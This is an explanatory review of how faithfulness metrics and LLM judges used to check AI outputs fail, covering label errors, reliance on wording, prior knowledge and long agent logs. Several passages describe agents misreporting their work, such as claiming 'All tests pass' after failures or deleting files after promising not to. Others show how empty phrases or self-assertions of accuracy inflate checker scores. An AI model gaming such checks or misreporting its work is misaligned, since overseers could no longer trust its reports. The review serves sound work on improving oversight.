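Godbole and Jia found that the checkers tended to pass unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with the source, and to flag supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. Splitting the source into 500-token pieces also caused false alarms, particularly when a claim drew on distant parts of the text. On a set of Wikipedia claims, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 36% of supported claims with splitting and 16% without it.

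All five checkers are now old, so their individual scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The main finding has held up better, since in 2026 Decider and GPT-6 Sol also had equal balanced accuracy but missed very different shares of unfaithful responses. Godbole and Jia advise users to check a metric against human labels in their own domain before relying on it, and that advice still holds.

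### Errors in the human labels

Godbole and Jia assumed that LLM-AggreFact's labels were accurate, which they listed as a limitation. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption for benchmarks of this kind. When Tang, Goyal and colleagues combined their nine datasets, they found 100 summaries that had opposite labels in two datasets. Of these conflicts, 98 were between FRANK and an earlier set of XSum labels. The researchers settled them by reading the summaries themselves. Agreement between annotators also varied widely. Kappa was 0.34 for the crowdworkers who labelled XSum summaries for QAGS, and about 0.8 in two datasets labelled by trained annotators or researchers.

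*TRUE* rechecked 80 texts on which the three best metrics all disagreed with the label, and judged the label wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 texts, it found 10 wrong labels. It attributes the higher rate to the difficulty of the cases and not to a general fault in the labels, which is fair. But good metrics differ mainly on hard cases, so the labels for those cases strongly affect the ranking.

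When unfaithful summaries are rare, even a 10% error rate in the labels can make a good checker score badly. Suppose 900 summaries are faithful and 100 unfaithful, and annotators get a random 10% of each group wrong. They label 180 summaries unfaithful, 90 correctly and 90 by mistake. A perfect checker would flag only the 90 correctly labelled ones, so it would appear to miss half of the unfaithful summaries. It would pass 810 of the 820 labelled faithful, which gives it a balanced accuracy of about 74%, lower than the current leaders' average on LLM-AggreFact. Real label errors aren't random, and LLM-AggreFact's error rate may be different, so the example doesn't show that the leaders are close to perfect. But it does show that nobody can tell how good a checker is from its balanced accuracy without knowing how good the labels are.

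### Averaging bias

Random labelling errors make metrics harder to compare, but errors biased in one direction can make the worse metric look better. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected annotators of such a bias. Most benchmarks give each summary one label and assume that it follows the all-claims rule. Zhang and colleagues thought that annotators might find it tedious to check every sentence and instead accept a summary when most of it was right.

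#### The test

The researchers had no human labels for individual sentences, so they used five open-weight language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters as judges. Each judge gave every sentence a 1 if the source supported it and a 0 if not. The researchers then combined a summary's scores by taking either the minimum, as the all-claims rule requires, or the mean. If annotators follow the rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

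That holds for a perfect judge. If annotators are strict, their labels are identical to the minimum, so the correlation is 1. The correlation with the mean is lower, but can be close. For summaries of *M* sentences, each faithful with probability *p*, Zhang and colleagues show that it is

√( *M* × *p*^(*M*−1) / (1 + *p* + … + *p*^(*M*−1)) )

With three sentences and *p* = 0.9, this is 0.95.

A judge's mistakes complicate the test because they affect the minimum more than the mean. One false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0, but lowers the mean of a three-sentence summary only to 0.67. With enough errors, the mean could outperform the minimum even if every annotator were strict. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would happen above an error rate of 17.5% on AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries and 32.2% on a mixed set called AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, it would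 not happen at any error rate below 50%. The calculation assumes that each sentence's faithfulness is independent of the others', and that a judge is equally likely to err in either direction.

To measure the judges' actual error rates, an annotator labelled every sentence in 25 randomly chosen summaries from each benchmark. The judges disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, and every rate was below the limit for its benchmark.

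#### The results

| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges for which the mean won | Minimum, largest judge | Mean, largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, human labels followed the mean more closely than the minimum for all five judges. The evidence is only partial on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, a set of longer summaries from several fields, because most of the gaps are small compared with the margins of error of around 0.08. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small gap doesn't rule out averaging by the annotators. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the gap was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

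Problems with the data make the two clear results less certain. HaluEval treated the original summaries as faithful and used ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions, so its labels don't come from annotators. The result there may show that some original summaries contain unsupported text, but it can't show how people judge summaries. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers and claims, and splitting them into sentences often produced fragments. The annotator marked 54% of the sampled sentences as unclear, leaving only 28 for measuring the judges' error rates. For two judges, the labels agreed with the maximum even better than with the mean. The maximum passes a text if any one sentence is supported, and nobody would use that rule deliberately, so something other than averaging is probably affecting the results.

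The error limits are also less secure than Zhang and colleagues suggest. In their own detailed figures for AggreFact-CNN, every judge's confidence interval extends above the 17.5% limit, although they state that the error rates are below the limits even after allowing for sampling error. The limit also depends on how often sentences are faithful, which they estimated from 82 sentences. For three-sentence summaries, their formulas give a limit of about 12% if 85% of sentences are faithful and less than 9% if 90% are. The judges' measured error rates on AggreFact-CNN were 12% to 16%.

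#### The audit

The manual audit is more convincing than the correlations. Zhang and colleagues called a summary *suspicious* if its label was "faithful" but all five judges flagged at least one sentence. This applied to 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. An annotator then reviewed up to 25 suspicious summaries from each benchmark, checking the sentences that all five judges had flagged:

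| Benchmark | Flagged sentences checked | Really unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 27 | 24 (89%) |

One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, while the article said they were six games from winning the title. Other errors were trivial, such as a leftover invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. An overseer would care about the first kind and ignore the second, but both count as unsupported under a strict definition.

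The audit probably missed some errors, since it considered only sentences that all five judges had flagged. In the random sample of 25 AggreFact-CNN summaries, the annotator found that 28% mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences. In the labels that Godbole and Jia used for that benchmark, between 4% and 18% of summaries are unfaithful, depending on the summarizer. The sample is small, but the comparison suggests that the benchmark's annotators labelled some summaries faithful despite an isolated error.

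Labels for single sentences have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to split 10,270 human-labelled sentences from two other datasets into smaller claims, about five per sentence. Five judges scored the claims, and for every judge on both datasets, the human labels followed the mean claim score more closely than the minimum. The researchers also reviewed 20 of the sentences that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges rejected a claim. Nine contained a real error, such as reporting unanimous support for a resolution when the source said only that "the ayes have it".

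#### Averaging or overlooking

These results show that some labels don't follow the all-claims rule, but they don't show that annotators average. An annotator who intends to apply the rule may still miss errors. If the annotator overlooks each false sentence 30% of the time, a summary with one false sentence gets a "faithful" label 30% of the time, and a summary with three false sentences gets that label less than 3% of the time. The labels would then follow the share of correct sentences, as they would if the annotator were averaging.

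The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer instructions might stop annotators from averaging but wouldn't help them notice more errors. The effect on someone choosing a metric is the same either way. Annotators most overrate summaries that are right except in one place, and overseers most need a checker for summaries like these.

### Why a stricter checker can rank lower

Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 summaries. In 850 every sentence is faithful, 100 contain one false sentence, and 50 are mostly false. The annotators reject only the 50 that are mostly false. A strict checker flags every summary with any false sentence, and a lenient one flags only those that are mostly false:

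| | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries flagged | 150 | 50 |
| Balanced accuracy against the labels | 94.7% | 100% |
| Flags that the labels confirm | 33% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy under the all-claims rule | 100% | 66.7% |

The lenient checker scores best on the benchmark because the annotators were lenient too, but it misses two thirds of the summaries that contain a false claim. Tuning or training a checker on such labels would make it worse at catching the false claims that an overseer wants it to find.

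However, a strict checker that disagrees with the labels isn't necessarily right. It may be rejecting fair paraphrases, as GauntletScore sometimes did on Wikipedia claims. You can't tell from a benchmark score whether the strictness is useful, so someone has to reread the disputed cases.

### Better labels

FRANK shows that the way researchers collect labels makes a large difference. Annotators judged one sentence at a time, with the rest of the summary in view. If they thought a sentence was wrong, they had to choose from seven types of error, such as a wrong name, a wrong time or place, or information missing from the article. They had to pass a test before starting, and the researchers kept checking them with artificial errors as they worked.

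Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each sentence, and the majority label agreed with an expert's at a kappa of 0.86. An earlier project had reached 0.65 with three workers, and no more than 0.74 with more than nine. Pagnoni and colleagues had also tried asking for a single grade for each summary, but dropped the idea because agreement was lower and the grade didn't show where the error was. The 0.86 comes from 20 summaries and one expert, so the exact figure is uncertain. Individual workers agreed with each other much less (0.58), which is a reason to keep using several.

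The results on smaller claims suggest that annotators should go further and label each claim within a sentence. Researchers can then calculate the minimum, the mean or any other summary score from the same labels, and users can see which rule a benchmark applies.

Metrics can help find labels that need another look, as they did for *TRUE* and in the averaging-bias audit. But rechecking only the cases where metrics disagree with the labels favours the metrics, because corrections can only raise their scores. It also cannot catch errors that both the metrics and the annotators missed. A fair review would include a random sample of cases where the metrics and labels agree.

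A test set also needs many good labels, especially for unfaithful summaries. The CNN/DailyMail part of LLM-AggreFact's test set has 57 unfaithful summaries. If a checker catches about half of them, the 95% margin of error on its recall is 13 percentage points either way. Measuring recall on unfaithful claims to within 10 points would take about 100 unfaithful examples, which would require labelling around 2,000 claims if 5% of claims are unfaithful.

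## Whether scores respond to errors or to wording

A metric can agree with human labels without detecting errors if it responds to something else that tends to accompany them. For example, it could respond to how much a summary rewords its source, because summaries that copy the source's sentences are usually faithful and rewording creates more chances for error.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 copied summaries, 450 of them faithful, and 500 reworded ones, 250 of them faithful. A metric that passes every copied summary and flags every reworded one would pass 450 of the 700 faithful summaries (64%) and flag 250 of the 300 unfaithful ones (83%), for a balanced accuracy of 74%. It would get this respectable score without distinguishing faithful from unfaithful summaries within either group.

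Controlled edits show whether a metric responds to errors or to wording. If it responds to wording, it would still pass a summary copied from the source after someone changed a number in it, and it would flag a faithful summary that someone had reworded.

### Copying as a stand-in for faithfulness

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) define a *spurious correlate* as a property that correlates with human judgement in a benchmark but not in a carefully built test set. For example, if a benchmark of chatbot replies contained only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker would seem to measure reply quality very well.

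A summary's *density*, a measure of copying, is roughly the average length of the passages it takes word for word from its article. On news summaries by 16 systems, FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness and at 0.59 with density. For DAE, which tests whether the article supports the grammatical relations between a summary's words, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did.

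A perfect metric would also correlate somewhat with density, because copied summaries are more often faithful. The rankings of systems are stronger evidence. Across all pairs of systems, ranking by density identified the more faithful one 81% of the time, compared with 80% for DAE and 79% for FactCC. Among faithful systems that copied little, the figures fell to 40%, 38% and 38%, worse than guessing. Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric to score faithfulness while penalizing it for encoding density. It ranked 85% of all pairs correctly and 59% of those in the difficult group, so metrics can avoid some of the dependence on density.

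### Adding errors to correct summaries

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel and colleagues (2020) added one, two or three errors to reference summaries of news articles and conversations, and checked whether ten metrics gave lower scores as the errors increased. Some scores rose instead. On one-sentence BBC summaries, ROUGE-1, calculated against the article, rose from 10.61 for the correct summaries to 10.92 for those with three errors that didn't involve names or other entities. FEQA, a question-answering metric, fell from 27.9 to 15.8 after three entity errors, but only to 26.1 after three errors of other kinds.

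Most of the other metrics fell as expected, some with a correlation of −1.00 between score and number of errors. But Gabriel and colleagues calculated each correlation from just three averages, so even a small drop could produce a strong correlation. BERTScore got −1.00 on the BBC summaries by falling from 83.5 to 83.2. On 500 summaries from a real system, the strongest correlation in the right direction was −0.17, and FEQA's were close to zero. A metric whose scores fall when artificial errors are added can therefore still miss the errors that systems actually make.

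Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, examined 140 cases that one such checker, FactCC, had got wrong. In one, a court had halted plans to restart two nuclear reactors, but FactCC passed a summary saying that the court had ordered the restart. The researchers then wrote rules that made four kinds of edit to claims. Swapping a word for its antonym made a claim false, and deleting a clause or phrase was meant to be harmless. Edits to numbers and names came in both true and false versions. They applied the rules to six sets of claims, which gave 24 test sets.

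The antonym results are the most revealing. They can be restated as the share of claims that each checker flagged before and after the swap, for sentences copied from an article and for reference summaries, which reword it heavily:

| Checker | Copied, unchanged | Copied, with antonym | Reference, unchanged | Reference, with antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (BERT) | 24% | 28% | 23% | 40% |
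| Entailment (RoBERTa) | 7% | 12% | 48% | 52% |
| Entailment (ELECTRA) | 20% | 26% | 26% | 33% |
| DAE | 33% | 35% | 22% | 25% |
| FEQA | 19% | 28% | 63% | 73% |
| FactCC | 27% | 35% | 59% | 63% |

Reversing the meaning of a word barely changed how often most of the checkers flagged a sentence. Whether the sentence was copied had a much larger effect on FactCC, FEQA and the RoBERTa model. FactCC's accuracy on the reference summaries rose from 41% to 63% after the swap, but only because it was already flagging most of them and those flags were now correct. The editing rules sometimes failed to make a claim false, but in samples of 50 for each kind of edit, more than 90% of the labels were right.

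Chen and colleagues fixed much of this with extra training data. They trained one version of FactCC on a subsample of its original data and another on the same subsample plus 34,912 edited examples. On copied sentences with a word replaced by its antonym, the first version flagged 27% and the second 86%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unchanged sentences. But they used the same rules to generate the extra training data and the test, so the result doesn't show that the second version would catch kinds of errors it wasn't trained on.

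### Sorting cases with a shallow classifier

Ramprasad and Wallace ran the most thorough test of this premise, published in 2024 and revised in November 2025. They tested one metric based on questions (QuestEval), one based on entailment (SummaC-Conv), three trained checkers (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) and one LLM judge (ChatGPT-DA, running on GPT-4o-mini).

They began by asking how far surface features alone can predict human labels. They trained a small neural network on six features:

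- the word pairs that the summary shares with the source
- the share of the summary's named entities that appear in the source
- the similarity of its sentences to the closest source sentences, according to a language model
- the share of new words
- the share of new sentences
- the length of the source relative to the summary

None of these can show whether a summary has reversed the meaning of a sentence. The network learned mainly from summaries by older systems, and the researchers then applied it to newer benchmarks. For each summary it gave a probability *p* that the summary was faithful, and its confidence was the distance of *p* from 0.5. They sorted the summaries by whether the prediction matched the human label:

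| | Top 80% of confidence | Bottom 20% of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction matches the label | Easy | Medium |
| Prediction contradicts the label | Hard | Medium |

Every metric had its highest AUC on the easy summaries and a much lower AUC on the hard ones. On the medium summaries, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply, while the trained checkers and the LLM judge dropped less.

The metrics would show this pattern if they used the same cues as the network, but mislabeled summaries could also produce it. When an annotator mislabels a summary that the network has judged correctly and confidently, the summary counts as hard. Wrong labels therefore collect in the hard group, where they would lower the AUC of even a perfect metric. The hard and easy groups also contain different summaries, and the hard ones may be difficult for other reasons. Comparing a metric's scores for the same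 summary before and after an edit avoids both problems.

### Corrections and harmless rewrites

For the edits, Ramprasad and Wallace used GenAudit, a dataset in which people had marked unfaithful summaries by language models and corrected them with as few changes as possible. These errors are better test material than artificial ones because a model made them during ordinary summarizing. Ramprasad and Wallace also prompted a GPT model to rewrite the summaries in eight other ways. Seven were changes of form, such as a paraphrase, simpler sentences, synonyms, a new sentence order or a negation that kept the meaning. The eighth was to add an irrelevant sentence from the source.

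Only the LLM judge consistently raised its score for the correction and left it roughly unchanged for the rewrites. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections, and the researchers report the same of SummaC-Conv in discussing a later experiment. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to harmless negations. One summary said that the author "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day", and the negated rewrite said that the author did not realize the test was not on the day they thought.

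Adding the irrelevant source sentence raised the scores of SummaC-Conv and the three trained checkers, often by as much as correcting the error did. The padding problem of average scores partly explains this, since the added sentence is true to the source. But the summary still contains the original error, so the higher score would mislead an overseer.

Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that the GPT model could have changed a fact while rewording, in which case a metric would be right to lower its score. They spot-checked examples and believe such errors are rare. Their paper names the rewriting model as GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4o-mini in another. If it was GPT-4o-mini, the same model wrote and judged the rewrites and might have missed its own mistakes, which would make the judge look more stable than it is. Errors in the rewrites wouldn't affect the corrections, which people made, and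 can't explain why an irrelevant sentence raises a score.

### Sentences without content

Ramprasad and Wallace made the last of their edits without a rewriting model. They took the summaries that each metric scored highest and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. These pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary is consistent with the document. Neither contains any information about the source.

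These phrases scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck when submitted in place of a summary. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. This gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. The LLM judge's scores hardly changed.

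Some cases are extreme, though the researchers chose them for effect. AlignScore gave 0.33 to the claim that the PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on November 29, 2013. Adding the assertion of consistency raised the score to 0.76, which would move the claim above a 0.5 threshold. MiniCheck gave 0.005 to a claim that water has "structural memory", 0.49 to the same claim followed by "The document discusses", and 0.98 to those three words alone.

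Nobody built these metrics to score sentence fragments, so odd scores on the bare fragment are weak evidence about how they handle ordinary summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace reply to this objection that developers present the metrics as working on any document and any summary, which makes it unclear what would count as an unsuitable input. That is a fair criticism of how the metrics are advertised, but it doesn't show that they fail in normal use. The objection is weaker against the results on corrections, which are ordinary summaries, and on the assertion of consistency when the text is an agent's work report. "I have checked that everything above is accurate" is a natural ending for such a report, and a system trained on the score could learn to add it.

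### Graded errors in answers

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) also tested metrics by adding errors, but to answers instead of summaries. It was published in September 2026 with the same experiments as a 2025 workshop paper. A language model paraphrased 100 correct answers and then made each one progressively more false in four steps. In an answer about American independence, the model changed the date from July 4 to August 5, then changed the year, and by the last step had written that the colonies escaped Spanish rule. The metrics compared each version with the correct answer. A good metric's scores would have a correlation close to −1 with the level of error.

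RAGAS, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one, reached −0.87 with GPT-4o-mini. Six open-weight LLM judges, which graded the whole answer from 1 to 5, reached only −0.62 to −0.74. The model wasn't the only reason for the difference, since Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it only split the answers into claims, which an entailment model then checked.

This need not contradict the LLM judge's good results in the previous experiments, because the two tests measure different things. Gharsallah and colleagues raised the number of false facts at each step, and a score based on the share of supported claims falls almost by design as false facts are added. An overseer cares more about the first false claim than about whether the score keeps falling after the tenth. Gharsallah and colleagues also made no harmless edits apart from the initial paraphrase, and they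 point out that a metric can track errors well and still give higher scores to empty phrases.

The four sets of experiments with edited texts cover different metrics and kinds of text, but in each, the scores of some commonly used metrics didn't reliably reflect a known change in the facts.

### What is open for current models

GPT-4o-mini was the most robust metric in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, and it was a small model even then. Stronger judges are probably no more easily swayed by a sentence that adds no information, but these tests can't establish that. The tests also predate the decision models that now lead LLM-AggreFact, which could resemble either the LLM judge or the trained checkers.

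There is some encouraging evidence that judges may not depend on wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studied judges that look for the step where an agent's run went wrong. A simple text classifier found that step in all 285 records, so the wording must have given it away. But when a model paraphrased the reasoning at that step, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 went from 58.6% to 58.9% and that of GPT-4.1 from 61.1% to 62.5%, neither a detectable change. The judges therefore showed no sign of depending on the wording, though they were still wrong about 40% of the time.

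The tests are easy to repeat on a new judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates them by generating versions of a text that should reverse the judge's verdict, along with paraphrases and layout changes that should not affect it.

### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

LLM judges have a weakness that a word-matching metric doesn't. They have learned a great deal about the world, and they may judge whether a claim is true instead of whether the source supports it. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, which pairs facts from Wikipedia with false versions, each with an article altered to fit. They gave GPT-4o-mini a true and a false summary with each article:

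| | Original article | Altered article |
|---|---|---|
| True summary | Supported | Unsupported |
| False summary | Unsupported | Supported |
| Judge scored the unsupported summary higher | 0.2% of cases | 3.1% of cases |

The judge still ranked nearly all the pairs correctly, but the average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries was significantly smaller with the altered articles, which makes any fixed threshold less reliable.

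The effect can be far larger. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 LLM judges to mark answers to questions against a reference answer and told them to follow the reference regardless. It then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was a wrong answer that the judge already believed, which is good evidence that the judge's own knowledge was the cause.

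Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. Firmer wording reduced GPT-4o's loss on those questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Newer models did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in the main comparison, and a version of Qwen3 trained to reason lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Lee and colleagues caution that they tested only question answering and that the same failure may not occur with summaries.

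Two other studies suggest the problem persists. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer questions using only a given passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way. The study tested question answering, but a model judging a summary also has to set aside what it knows.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested recent judges on sentences that other models had written from lists of true, invented or false facts. On a five-point scale of faithfulness, Kimi K3 scored the sentences 0.35 points higher than people did when the facts were true, but only 0.16 points higher when they were false. This 0.19-point difference in bias would rarely change the verdict on one text. But the study was designed to measure whether the writing models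 were less faithful to false facts, and that effect was only 0.05 points by Kimi K3's scores and 0.18 by those of another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that a judge can agree well with people overall and still have a bias that looks like a property of the systems it is judging.

A judge's prior knowledge may affect its scores less for agent logs, because logs rarely contradict general knowledge and no judge can know in advance what happened in a particular run. Lee and colleagues' results suggest this, since they found smaller losses on questions about fast-changing facts, where a judge has less knowledge to fall back on. But a judge does know what usually happens, for instance that agents run the tests before they report that the tests pass, and the cases that matter most to an overseer are those in which the usual thing didn't happen. None of these experiments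 on judges' knowledge used agent logs, but deleting the test run from a log would be a simple way to repeat them.

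## Long and technical source records

Researchers tested most faithfulness metrics on news articles, which a model can usually read in one go. An overseer's source record can be hundreds of times longer, and much of it may be code, commands and error messages. The third premise is that the metrics still work on records like these.

### What goes wrong as the source grows

The simplest problem is that many metrics run on small language models with low input limits and cut off any part of the source that exceeds them. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, note that such metrics discard over half of a long document on average. Cutting off the end of an agent's log is especially harmful because the final test run is usually there. A metric could then flag a true claim about those tests as unsupported, or pass a claim that the test results contradict.

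Even if the whole source fits in the metric's input, the evidence for a claim may be scattered. "The agent found and fixed the login bug" could depend on a diagnosis at step 20, an edit at step 75 and a test at step 140, none of which supports the sentence by itself.

Other claims condense a large part of the record. To check "Most of the failed commands were timeouts", a reader has to find every failed command, work out why it failed and count the timeouts. *Oolong* (2025) is a benchmark of such questions, whose answers depend on classifying items throughout a long text and combining the results.

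The usual benchmarks barely test these abilities. *Fast and Faithful* (2026), which extends a small checker to longer inputs, says that existing benchmarks don't require reasoning over long texts. It therefore uses a new test set made from documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, with errors inserted into half of the responses.

### Scoring by retrieval

A common remedy is the retrieval method whose formula appeared earlier, which gives the metric only the passages that seem relevant to each summary sentence. Bishop and colleagues proposed the version that Mujahid and colleagues later tested. It has six steps:

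1. Split the summary and the source into sentences.
2. Convert each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each summary sentence, find the *K* source sentences with the most similar embeddings. Bishop and colleagues set *K* to 3.
4. Extend each of these into a passage by adding the *w* sentences on either side of it.
5. Score the summary sentence against each passage and keep the highest score.
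6. Average the results over all the summary sentences.

The method is fast because it runs the metric on only 1% to 2% of the source sentences. Bishop and colleagues scored 15 summaries in 8 seconds, compared with 134 seconds when they ran the metric on every sentence.

### What the maximum hides

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent's log shows all tests passing at step 40. The agent then makes more edits, and three tests fail at step 90. Its work report says "All tests pass." With *K* = 2, retrieval finds both results:

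| Passage | Score for "All tests pass" |
|---|---|
| Step 40: all 212 tests passed | 0.95 |
| Step 90: 3 of 212 tests failed | 0.04 |

The sentence gets the higher score, 0.95. If the report's other two sentences score 0.90 and 0.85, the whole report gets 0.90, the same score it would have got if the tests had never failed.

Taking the minimum score would catch this error but cause many false alarms, because irrelevant passages score low just as contradictory ones do, and most sentences will have an irrelevant passage among their *K*. A better rule would separate contradiction from irrelevance and prioritize the latest relevant result. But retrieval would still have to find step 90. If the failure appears in the log only as an error message, it may not resemble "All tests pass" closely enough to be retrieved.

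This method can't check the claim "No files were deleted." If the claim is true, the log probably contains no passage that establishes it, so the claim gets a low score when it should get a high one. If the agent wrote "I won't delete any files" at step 5 and deleted a folder at step 60, the promise would score highly, although it isn't evidence of what the agent did later. The passage recording the deletion would score low, so it wouldn't affect the maximum. Raising *K* until it covered the whole log wouldn't help, because adding passages can never lower a maximum.

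Retrieval works much better when a claim's evidence is in one place. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave an LLM judge another model's answers to questions, along with the short texts those answers were based on. When the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole text. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. The judge received the selected sentences together, which avoids the problem of scoring each sentence separately and keeping only the highest score, where a contradiction in another sentence can be missed.

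A possible compromise is to check locally first and then globally. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a detector that compares each claim with overlapping passages, then runs a second, global stage. The global stage could combine the results of steps 40 and 90 if it receives both.

### Early tests against human labels

Bishop and colleagues tested retrieval on LongSciVerify, a set of 90 summaries of medical and physical-science articles. Three experts labelled each summary. BARTScore with retrieval had a Kendall correlation of 0.61 with their labels on both kinds of article. Without retrieval, using truncated articles, its correlation was 0.39 on the medical articles and 0.49 on the physical-science articles. FactCC's correlations were slightly below zero.

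However, the experts judged three sentences per summary, and for each sentence they saw only the two passages from the article with the most similar embeddings. If the evidence against a claim was elsewhere in the article, both the experts and the metric could miss it. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of how well the metric detects errors that those passages don't reveal.

LongEval, an earlier set of 40 medical summaries, avoids this problem because its annotators considered the entire article. On these summaries, BARTScore with retrieval reached only 0.29, while ROUGE-2, which here measured the word pairs shared with the article, reached 0.26. Forty summaries are too few to show whether that difference is real. Retrieval's advantage was much smaller when annotators weren't limited to retrieved passages, though the two datasets also used different summarizers.

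Labels like these are scarce because they take so much work. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, reviewed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries. They also found that annotators' scores were more consistent when they judged each clause instead of the whole summary. For summaries of science-fiction stories, the average standard deviation on a 100-point scale was 18.5 when annotators graded whole summaries and 6.8 when the researchers averaged their clause judgments.

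Judging only half the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89. That saves work when comparing summaries, but it would miss a single false clause half the time. Krishna and colleagues also tried pointing annotators to matching sentences in the source. This helped only if the summary was mostly correct or mostly copied, so people, too, get limited help from retrieval on the summaries that most need checking.

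### A stress test on fiction, law and science

In November 2025, Mujahid and colleagues repeated the harmless edits from the short-document tests on summaries of much longer sources. They used 260 summaries of science-fiction stories, 351 of European Court of Human Rights judgments and 100 that each drew on several computer-science papers. The sources averaged about 6,100 tokens for the stories, 10,800 for the judgments and 14,700 for the papers.

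GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways, such as paraphrasing it, condensing it or introducing negations that were supposed to keep the meaning. Six metrics then scored the originals and the rewrites. The table gives some of the average scores:

| Metric | Legal: original | Legal: paraphrased | Legal: negated | Fiction: original | Fiction: negated | Science: original | Science: negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
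| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The scores of the originals are already a problem. Mujahid and colleagues describe all these summaries as written by people, and most are probably faithful, yet AlignScore gave the fiction summaries an average of 0.18. An overseer who used the common threshold of 0.5 would reject most of them. (BARTScore's figures are converted probabilities, so that threshold makes no sense for it.)

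#### Negation

Six of the seven edits had little effect on UniEval and MiniCheck, changing their average scores on any dataset by at most 0.04 and 0.07 respectively. The seventh, negation, sharply lowered both metrics' scores on all three datasets. Mujahid and colleagues see this drop as a failure to recognise equivalent statements.

The drop may be partly correct, because negation seems to have changed the meaning of many summaries. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for every other edit. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence can look contradictory alone while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in their example, a statement that certain systems learn from observations of fluids becomes "Data-driven neural solvers do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics", which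 is false. A good metric should score such a summary lower, so AlignScore's small rise on the negated fiction summaries could be a worse result than the drop.

#### Legal text

Scores were least stable on the court judgments, where paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38 and SummaC-Conv's from 0.33 to 0.21. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that long sentences and specialised terms make legal text harder for the metrics. Scores were most stable on the scientific summaries, possibly because several papers repeat the same facts, so a reworded sentence can still match one of the papers.

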